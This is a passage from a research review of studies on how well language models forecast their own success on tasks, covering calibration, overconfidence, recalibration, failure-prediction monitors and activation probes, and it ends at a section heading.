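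The threshold of 0.8 is well above the break-even point of 0.5. Barkan and colleagues used the models' decisions to estimate how much each model valued additional dollars, and found that all of them were risk-averse. A cautious threshold partly offsets overconfidence, which is why a modest drop in confidence led to a large drop in acceptances.

These profits may be higher than the models would earn on ordinary work, because the contracts left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. Those tasks are presumably the hardest to forecast.

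### One hundred open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on research mathematics. On August 12, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra compiled a list of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with differential equations. The model had to choose only conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, half of them little known and half moderately well known. It gave each one a probability. Many copies of the model worked on the list until September 1, using web search and computing tools.

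Khaitan and colleagues then removed 13 entries. Eight already had solutions on the day of the forecasts, and five misstated the intended problem. In two of those five, the model had found a correct answer only because the listed version lacked a condition. The model settled nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, with proofs that a computer checked in the formal language Lean.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled | Share settled |
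|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 0.103 |

The forecasts added up to about 54 solutions. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. Khaitan and colleagues report that a common mistake was treating a plausible reduction as a full proof. For example, the model gave itself a 0.90 chance of solving one conjecture but only reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

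The model's estimates were much better at ranking the conjectures than as literal probabilities. The AUROC was 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated 0.75 or higher (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only a few attempts would have done well to start with the highest-rated conjectures.

The evidence for the ranking is thin, however, because there were only nine successes. One argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three, so the successes formed six independent groups. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for these links, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also did not hold effort constant. If the copies worked harder on the conjectures with high forecasts, that alone would have made the forecasts look more informative.

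### Choosing the problems by the forecast

The model made forecasts only for conjectures it had picked for their high chances of being settled, and such selection can make a forecaster look overconfident even if its errors cancel out overall. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of settling each of 1,000 conjectures, but it rates 138 of them at 0.6 and the other 862 at 0.02. Its forecasts average 0.10, which is right. But it will settle only about 14 of the 138 conjectures it rates at 0.5 or more, although its average forecast for them is 0.6. Selecting the highly rated conjectures leaves out the underestimates that balance the overestimates.

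Selection could therefore explain the whole gap between 0.617 and 0.103 in principle, but that doesn't make the forecasts more believable. A calibrated forecaster succeeds on 60% of the problems it rates at 0.6, even if the problems are chosen by their ratings. The forecaster in the example is unbiased on average but badly calibrated. The study is good evidence that a high rating from this model greatly overstates its chances on this kind of conjecture. Whether the model overrates itself on conjectures in general is unknown, because nobody recorded its forecasts for the ones it left out.

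The ranking probably looks worse than it is because the list excluded problems the model had no chance of solving. Including them would have added many easy comparisons.

### Small and large models at the command line

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) avoids the selection problem and measures success rates directly. It studies terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to repair software or set up a server. The study compared GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for terminal work. Each model read only the task description and estimated its probability of success. Suvarna and colleagues averaged five such estimates and compared the average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts at the task. The tasks came from two test sets, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder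 Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks).

| Model | TBLite, forecast | TBLite, success | Terminal-Bench, forecast | Terminal-Bench, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

All three models were overconfident, the small ones more so. On one task about logging in over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

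A model can become less overconfident by getting better at the tasks, without getting better at forecasting. On TBLite, Tmax-9B's success rate was 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, while its average forecast was only 3 points lower. Tmax-9B was therefore less overconfident mostly because it solved more tasks.

The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had given its overall success rate as its estimate for every task, the scores would have been 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. No model beat this baseline, although using it requires measuring the model's success rate first. Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROC, which measures how well estimates rank tasks, so the estimates might still be useful for ranking.

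### Rating a whole type of task

A company might prefer to ask once whether a model is good at a type of work instead of asking about every task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using 31 tables of data about patients, flights, bank customers and other subjects. Four models had to read one row and predict a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has diabetes. They first read a description of the table and the fact to be predicted, then rated their own skill as a predicted AUROC, on a scale from 1 to 5, and as a number between 0 and 1.

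For the three smaller models, these ratings had no correlation with how well the model then did. For GPT-4o, the largest, they did correlate with performance, but more weakly than the spread of the probabilities the model gave to different rows, which involves no self-rating. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across tables and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B, likely because a model with no basis for its predictions gives almost every row the same probability. Measuring the spread requires no correct answers, but the model has to make its predictions first, so the spread can't replace an advance estimate.

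Models' ratings of their own ability on a type of task may be inaccurate partly because the types are too broad. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict other columns of the same tables, only 19% of the variation in its performance was between tables. The rest was between questions about the same table, so no single rating for "medical records" could have been accurate.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may rate themselves better. But in a more recent paper, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models also predicted their own behaviour better when they saw specific questions. The correlation between how often they predicted they would behave in certain ways and their measured behaviour was 0.04 when they had only an abstract description and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

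### The newest models

No public measurement of advance estimates seems to exist yet for the models released in autumn 2026. The nearest evidence is about confidence in answers. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that the model had confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real or AI-generated and stated their confidence. Most of the June 2026 models were overconfident, the worst by 29 percentage points. The leading July models were nearly calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

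A few weeks later, a model from the same GPT-5.6 Sol line overestimated its chances on the conjectures by 51 points. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure is for an answer to a simple question, while this one is for a proof not yet begun, on problems the model had chosen. Still, good calibration on one kind of task doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

### A useful ranking and a believable probability

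The model's forecasts helped somewhat in choosing which conjecture to try first, but not in deciding whether any was worth trying. If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the break-even success rate is 0.5. The forecasts implied that all 87 conjectures were worth attempting under this condition, but no group in the table reached that rate, and attempting all of them would have produced nine gains and 78 losses.

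A model can choose the best few tasks from a list if it correctly ranks its chances of success, but it needs accurate probabilities to decide whether to accept a single task or to estimate how many tasks will succeed.

A model's estimates can also be fairly accurate on average but rank tasks poorly. *AgentTime* (2026) shows this problem in coding agents' forecasts of their own running time, rather than of their success. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average, and the tasks took 85. But it predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, however long they took. When one task took ten times as long as another, the fitted forecast was only about 1.7 times as long. Such forecasts could be used to book server time for a hundred tasks, but not to pick out the short ones.

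When the outcome of a task varies by chance between attempts, even perfect advance estimates have an AUROC below 1. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates comparisons between tasks from comparisons between attempts at the same task. An advance estimate is the same for every attempt at a task, so comparisons within a task always tie. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on one task and 20% on another, and forecasts exactly those rates. Over many attempts at both, its AUROC is 0.80. A score near 0.7 may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

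### What recalibration can repair

Simple recalibration uses a record of past forecasts and outcomes to adjust new forecasts. One can subtract the average excess, for instance, or replace each forecast with the success rate that similar forecasts had before. On the 87 conjectures, the first method would have worked like this:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the model stated them | 0.351 |
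| 0.5 for every conjecture | 0.250 |
| 0.103 for every conjecture | 0.093 |
| The model's forecasts minus 0.513 | 0.087 |

Subtracting 0.513 from the model's estimates removes three quarters of their error. Almost all of that improvement comes from matching the model's actual success rate, which is about one conjecture settled in ten. The model's ranking of the conjectures makes the corrected estimates only slightly more accurate than a constant estimate of 0.103. Even this small advantage is overstated, because the correction was calculated from the same outcomes used to test it.

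*Last Step Matters* (2026) points out that an adjustment that preserves the order of the forecasts can still change which of them pass a fixed threshold. Choosing a better threshold can also increase earnings. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calculates what GPT-4.1 would earn on $1 contracts, half of them solvable, if a simple rule accepted every job with a forecast above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, which would be right if the forecasts were calibrated, GPT-4.1 accepts everything and earns nothing. At 0.97, the best threshold given its actual record, it earns about 10 cents per offer. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents. The 40-cent difference comes from GPT-4.1's poor ability to distinguish solvable jobs from unsolvable ones, which changing the threshold can't fix.

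The value of a threshold also depends on the mix of jobs. A threshold that accepted 50% of the jobs a model can solve and 30% of those it can't would produce GPT-4.1's 10 cents.

| Share of jobs the model can solve | Success on accepted jobs | Profit per offer with the threshold | Profit per offer, accepting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | −$0.06 | −$0.40 |
| 50% | 63% | $0.10 | $0 |
| 70% | 80% | $0.26 | $0.40 |

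If most jobs are too hard, the best choice is to decline everything, and if most are easy, it is to accept everything. This ranking helps only when the mix is between those extremes. Barkan and colleagues found the same pattern in the real forecasts. Even with the best threshold for each mix, the models did better than chance only within a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

The table also shows why a correction can fail on new work. A forecast just above the threshold might mean a 42% chance of success in one collection of jobs and an 80% chance in another. Corrections sometimes carry over between similar test sets, such as the two in the terminal study. The models overestimated their success by an average of 13, 22 and 38 points on TBLite, and by 15, 24 and 41 points on Terminal-Bench. Subtracting the TBLite averages from the Terminal-Bench forecasts would have reduced the average overestimate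 to 2 or 3 points. But when Kadavath and colleagues moved their trained models to school mathematics, the estimates were too low or too high depending on the training data, so a correction learned elsewhere could have made them worse.

Recalibration also can't separate tasks that received the same forecast. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested gave their highest rating, usually 100%, to between 50 and 100 of the programming tasks. Recalibration can lower that rating to the share of those tasks the model solved, but predicting which of them will fail requires new information about the tasks or the model.

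## Whether seeing the work improves the estimate

Seeing an attempt improves an ideal forecaster's estimate, because it adds to what the forecaster already knew. Suppose a model solves a kind of task 60% of the time. Before seeing the work, the best estimate is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Suppose also that half of the finished solutions look clean, and that 90% of those are right, compared with 30% of the others. After seeing the work, the forecaster can estimate 0.9 for the clean solutions and 0.3 for the others, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.15.

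The gain from seeing a solution depends on judging it accurately. If every finished solution appears correct to the forecaster and it always predicts 0.9, its expected squared error is 0.33, which is higher than if it had not seen the solutions.

### Estimates before and after a software task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming jobs that require changing 107 lines in four files on average. Three leading models of the time each attempted every task once, and separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One copy made an advance estimate after reading the task and exploring the code. Another made an after-the-fact estimate with the same information plus the finished patch, meaning the proposed changes to the code. Neither copy could run the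 tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after, told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score, after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, after, told to find bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score, overall success rate for every task | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

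All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before seeing the patch than after. Each model solved only 22 to 35 of the tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after; for Claude, they are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Kaddour and colleagues call the agreement between the models suggestive, but three independent results would all point the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and these results aren't fully independent because the models worked on the same tasks.

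In the study, access to the patch did not visibly improve ranking, and no version of the estimate did better than always forecasting the model's overall success rate. This doesn't show that advance estimates are better. A reviewer that could run the code might do much better.

### Anchoring on a plausible patch

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewing copy anchors on the patch, meaning that it gives the patch too much weight because it is already in view. In one task, the model had to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Its advance estimate was 45%, and it gave a good reason for doubt: it needed the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, the software underneath, and had nowhere to look it up. The patch supplied a name and tidy code around it. After reading the patch, the reviewing copy wrote that the "logic seems sound" and estimated 82%, but the patch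 failed.

In this case, the uncertainty remained but wasn't visible in the patch. The model that wrote the patch presumably lacked the same information, but it had to put some name in the code, and the code doesn't show whether that name was a guess.

One example can't show how common this is. Seeing the patch didn't consistently raise the average estimate, as it should have if plausible patches usually inflated confidence. The average rose only from 70% to 73% for GPT, and it fell from 64% to 61% for Claude and from 99% to 77% for Gemini. Anchoring could still make the ranking of tasks less accurate without raising the average. If a model writes equally tidy code for tasks it can and can't do, reading the code would bring its estimates for easy and hard tasks closer together.

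A preference for their own code doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when an attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. The table gives the average at each stage.

| | Tasks solved | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
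|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on and recovered when the patch was complete. Average confidence on successful and failed attempts stayed within five points throughout, so the fall did little to show which attempts would fail. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded (by 46 points, against 38 on those that failed). Perhaps confidence fell because the work was unfinished, whether or not it was going well.

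For GPT, the ECE improved from 0.32 at the first of these checkpoints to 0.19 at the last, but the AUROC was 0.53 at both. The average estimate had moved closer to the true success rate, but the model was no better at telling which attempts would succeed, so the improved calibration doesn't show that it was learning how the attempt was going.

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software bugs, with up to 70 tool calls per task. Each model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. The researchers told the models that they were being judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success at the tasks.

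All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the final estimate ranked the tasks significantly better than the estimate after the first call.

The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks improved early in the work, then fell below its starting level. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to how quickly confidence rose. For example, a model might start at about 0.7 on every task, then reach 0.9 within ten calls on the tasks it will solve and after sixty calls on the tasks it will fail. Its estimates would separate the two groups well after ten calls but no longer do so after sixty. The models seem to have grown more confident as they kept working, even when they were making no progress.

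The difference in setup may explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, in the same conversation, where it could still see its earlier estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model to judge a partial record of the work. Changes in confidence during the work did not reliably predict the outcome in either study, so a rule that stops an agent whenever its confidence drops would stop many attempts that would have succeeded.

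### What a bug-hunting prompt changed

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing copy to find problems in the patch before giving its estimate. In one task, a patch for the book catalogue Open Library added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer judged this consistent with the surrounding code and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find problems traced the data to a later function that would drop the new field, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance.

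Across the 100 tasks, the prompt lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and gave the best Brier score for every model. It also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

All the models were far too confident, so lower estimates would have improved these scores even if the review had provided no information. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so the prompt only lowered its estimates overall. Ordinary recalibration corrected the overconfidence better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 (although an error that small on 100 tasks suggests that the correction was fitted to the same outcomes). Claude's estimates fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. These two models may have found real faults, but neither difference is statistically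 significant.

### Knowing the task without knowing the attempt

Watching an attempt can help a forecaster judge how hard the task is and whether this particular attempt is going well. An ordinary AUROC combines the two. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, separate them with an example of two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor, without looking at any attempt, gives every attempt at the easier task a 0.9 chance of success and every attempt at the harder one a 0.1 chance.

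There are ten successes and ten failures in total, which makes 100 pairs.

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| easier task | harder task | 81 | 81 |
| easier task | easier task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| harder task | harder task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| harder task | easier task | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC, which uses all the pairs, is 90 / 100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC, which uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, is 0.5. The predictor knows which task is hard and nothing about which attempt will work. In general,

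pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that it was about 0.0007. The pooled score then contains practically no information about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

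Many published systems monitor an agent at work and predict whether it will fail, with pooled AUROCs often between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained such predictors on 80,036 attempts at software tasks by three Llama models, and compared them with a rule that uses only how often the same model failed the same task on its other attempts.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
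|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the attempt | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate on the task, nothing from this attempt | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The rule that uses no information from the attempt has by far the best pooled score. The predictors that use the attempt do get some information from it, but slowly, and with a stronger agent they got almost none. On 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

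In a third collection with 17 models, the failures of stronger models were again harder to detect. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because the collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs across all 17 models. A possible explanation is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong agent's failed attempt looks much like a successful one until the tests run.

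Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Continue or Restart?* from 147,002 attempts. Almost half of these are the same Qwen3-Coder attempts, and the two teams share an author, so the studies are only partly independent. After 20,000 tokens, the models had already run some tests in most attempts, yet the within-task AUROC was about 0.50 for all four combinations of model and software. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained a small language model on pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, so that it could not rely on task difficulty. It also scored 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51).

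On the Qwen3-Coder attempts, some predictive signal appeared later. The within-task AUROC reached 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, when only 23% of the attempts were still running. Even comparing the agent's final edits with the reference solution, which no monitor would have, gave an AUROC of only 0.62.

The same gap appears in mathematics. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) scored 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 according to how often the model's other answers to the same problem were right. This method ignores the text of both the problem and the answer, yet its AUROC was 0.87. In a separate test, a probe that read a small model's activations after four tokens of reasoning had a pooled AUROC of 0.85 but a within-problem AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. On three of 22 problems, however, the rare failures were recognisable from the start. On two of those three,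 the failed answers were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

Bulut points out that when a dataset contains one attempt per problem, w is 0 and every comparison is between problems. This applies to both Kaddour's and Barkan's experiments. A forecaster can raise its score in them by identifying which tasks are hard, and an advance estimate can already contain that information. This makes it less surprising that seeing the patch helped so little, but doesn't fully explain it. One attempt in every pair had failed, so a reviewer that recognised failed patches would have scored close to 1.

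### What each kind of knowledge is good for

Deciding which tasks to attempt requires knowing which are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts at 500 software tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens. Attempting the tasks in rotation solved 53 of them. Choosing tasks by their typical token use and another model's success on them, and updating as results came in, solved 162. The test somewhat favored the second method, which was given each task's average token use from the start.

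Stopping a bad attempt early requires knowledge about the attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found no improvement in a similar replay when they added a monitor that stopped unpromising attempts. They then simulated better monitors and estimated that early stopping would start to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt.

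Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarting instead, with a single token limit covering both the abandoned attempt and its replacement. In 216 of 224 comparisons, letting the first attempt continue either solved more tasks without using more tokens or solved as many tasks with fewer tokens. Restarting wastes the tokens spent exploring the code, and the replacement has to explore it again with fewer tokens left.

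These monitors observed agents from the outside, and an agent's own estimate might draw on more information. But an estimate given partway through an attempt should be tested the same way, with several attempts at each task, before anyone uses it to decide whether to stop the attempt.

### Questions in English and Marathi

On short questions, seeing the answer usually improved the models' estimates. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chances of being correct before and after answering 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. He repeated the test with all of these translated into Marathi, a language of western India, and added 201 questions about local events that native speakers had written in Marathi. The table gives the results for the English questions and the local ones.

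| Model and questions | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, local Marathi | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
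| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The AUROC was higher after answering in seven of the eight rows, but most of the gains were small. The one large gain was Claude's on mathematics, where its advance estimates ranked the problems no better than guessing. Part of that gain may come from the 450-token output limit, which would have cut off long solutions and made them easy to recognise as wrong.

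On logic puzzles, Claude's estimates became worse in both calibration and ranking after it answered. Kale suggests that writing out the reasoning can produce false certainty, much as a tidy patch seems to do in software.

Translation changed the ECE by at most 0.05 in either direction, whether the estimate came before or after the answer. Local questions were much harder to judge. GPT's advance estimates had an ECE of 0.21 on translated trivia and 0.42 on local questions, where their ranking was close to guessing. How well the models assess themselves therefore seems to depend more on the subject than on the language, though Kale notes that the local questions also differ from the trivia in other ways.

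Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by the type of error. When the model had made up facts, seeing its answer lowered its average confidence only slightly, from 84% before answering to 76% after.

Kale's earlier study, which trained a predictor on a probe's ratings, offers only limited confirmation because its results for the same two closed models probably come from the same answers. The averages are nearly identical to those above. The study also adds five open models, for which AUROC on mathematics rose only from 0.59 before the models answered to 0.62 afterward.

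### Ratings of finished work as training labels

The software results suggest that a model's ratings of its finished work are a poor substitute for verified outcomes when training advance estimates. GPT's ratings were far too high on average. Their ranking of the tasks was close to chance, and subtracting a constant from every rating would not change it. GPT's untrained advance estimates ranked the tasks at least as well, so training on the ratings could easily have made those estimates worse.

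Ratings from the middle of an attempt would be even worse training labels. Claude's average rating for the same set of tasks was 58%, 37%, 17% or 61%, depending on when Kaddour and colleagues asked for it. A predictor trained on these ratings would mostly learn how the timing of the question affects the answer.

Even a rater that distinguishes successes from failures perfectly can produce useless labels. Take two tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose the rater gives these scores:

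| | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task (90% succeed) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Harder task (10% succeed) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every success has a higher rating than every failure, so the AUROC is 1, both pooled and within each task. But averaging the ratings removes this distinction between attempts. The average is 0.5 for both tasks, so a predictor trained on the ratings would learn to output 0.5 for both.

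A high after-the-fact AUROC is therefore not enough to justify using ratings as labels. A developer would have to collect ratings for several attempts at each of a few hundred tasks, average them by task, and compare the averages with measured success rates. None of these studies did this. Claude's ratings on mathematics look like the best candidate, since they contained information that its advance estimates lacked. But each problem had only one attempt, so it isn't clear how much of that information was about the problem rather than the particular answer.

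Training can make a model's ratings more reliable. On mathematics, Finlay and colleagues found that CALIBER gave a 7B model better-calibrated after-the-fact estimates than any single-estimate method they tested. But that training requires verified outcomes, which a developer could use to train the advance estimate directly.

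## Reading the chance of success from internal activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can estimate its chance of success without asking it to predict this. Two recent studies did so by training probes to predict success from activations recorded before the model writes its first token.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple kind of probe:

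1. Run the model on a question and save one layer's activations at the question's last token.
2. Let the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Average the saved activations over the questions the model got right, and separately over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w.
4. For a new question with activations h, subtract the midpoint m of the two averages and measure how far the result lies along w:

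score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction from wrong to right is then (2, 0), and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, its distance past the midpoint along that direction, which puts it slightly on the successful side. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

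This score ranks questions but isn't a probability. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a logistic regression to right-or-wrong labels and a ridge regression to success rates, then uses separate questions to convert the logistic scores into calibrated probabilities. The probes that Yang and colleagues compared with stated confidence were also trained on measured success rates.

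### Hindsight in a probe's labels

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the question don't depend on anything it writes later. A probe that reads these activations therefore can't use a finished answer or any written reasoning. However, as with any estimate made before answering, the model may already have retrieved a simple fact by that point.

The training labels still come from finished attempts, so any fault in how researchers collected them affects the probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature zero, so their probes predict whether that answer is correct rather than the success rate at ordinary settings. They counted "I don't know" as incorrect. Dropping those attempts would have inflated the share of answers labeled correct.

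Crude grading is a more serious problem. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that rule-of-thumb correctness labels can create an apparent signal in the activations that persists in tests of transfer to new data. For example, if a grader often rejects correct long answers, a probe could score well just by predicting the answer's length.

Accurate labels can also correlate with something irrelevant to the model's ability. If a dataset combines easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe can predict success by detecting which year a question is about. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure questions about older facts, which the model often gets wrong even though its training data probably contained the answers.

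### Trained on trivia, tested on other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA. They tested the probes on new trivia questions and on five other datasets, which asked for the country a city is in, a well-known person's birth year, the winner of an Olympic event, the result of simple arithmetic, and the answer to a school mathematics problem (GSM8K).

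They compared each probe with the model's stated confidence and with a text predictor. The text predictor was a logistic regression trained on the same outcomes, but its input was a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
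| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Years of birth | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic winners | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, and for all six when the researchers replaced the predictor's logistic regression with boosted decision trees. So the probe's good results on trivia don't show that the activations contain any information about success beyond what is in the wording of the question.

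On the other datasets, excluding GSM8K, the probe had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Apparently the text predictor had learned patterns specific to trivia, while the probe had learned something more general. Training the probe on about 160 questions gave fairly good results, and training it on 2,560 worked as well as using the full set of 48,540.

Accuracy was poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best was layer 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model.

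Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The probe gave those questions lower scores than questions the models answered wrongly. This is partly a result of how the probe was built, because the average for failures included the "I don't know" questions. But it also included ordinary wrong answers, so the labels alone don't explain why the "I don't know" questions scored lower.

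For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest probe scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. So the probe may be measuring how familiar the person is to the model, which predicts success at recalling facts but not at multi-step reasoning.

That would fit the failure on GSM8K, but the test conditions were also unusual. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems because the prompt didn't ask them to reason first. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, mostly with stronger models, had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.78. So the activations contain information about success in mathematics, but not along the direction that works for trivia.

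### Mathematics and code

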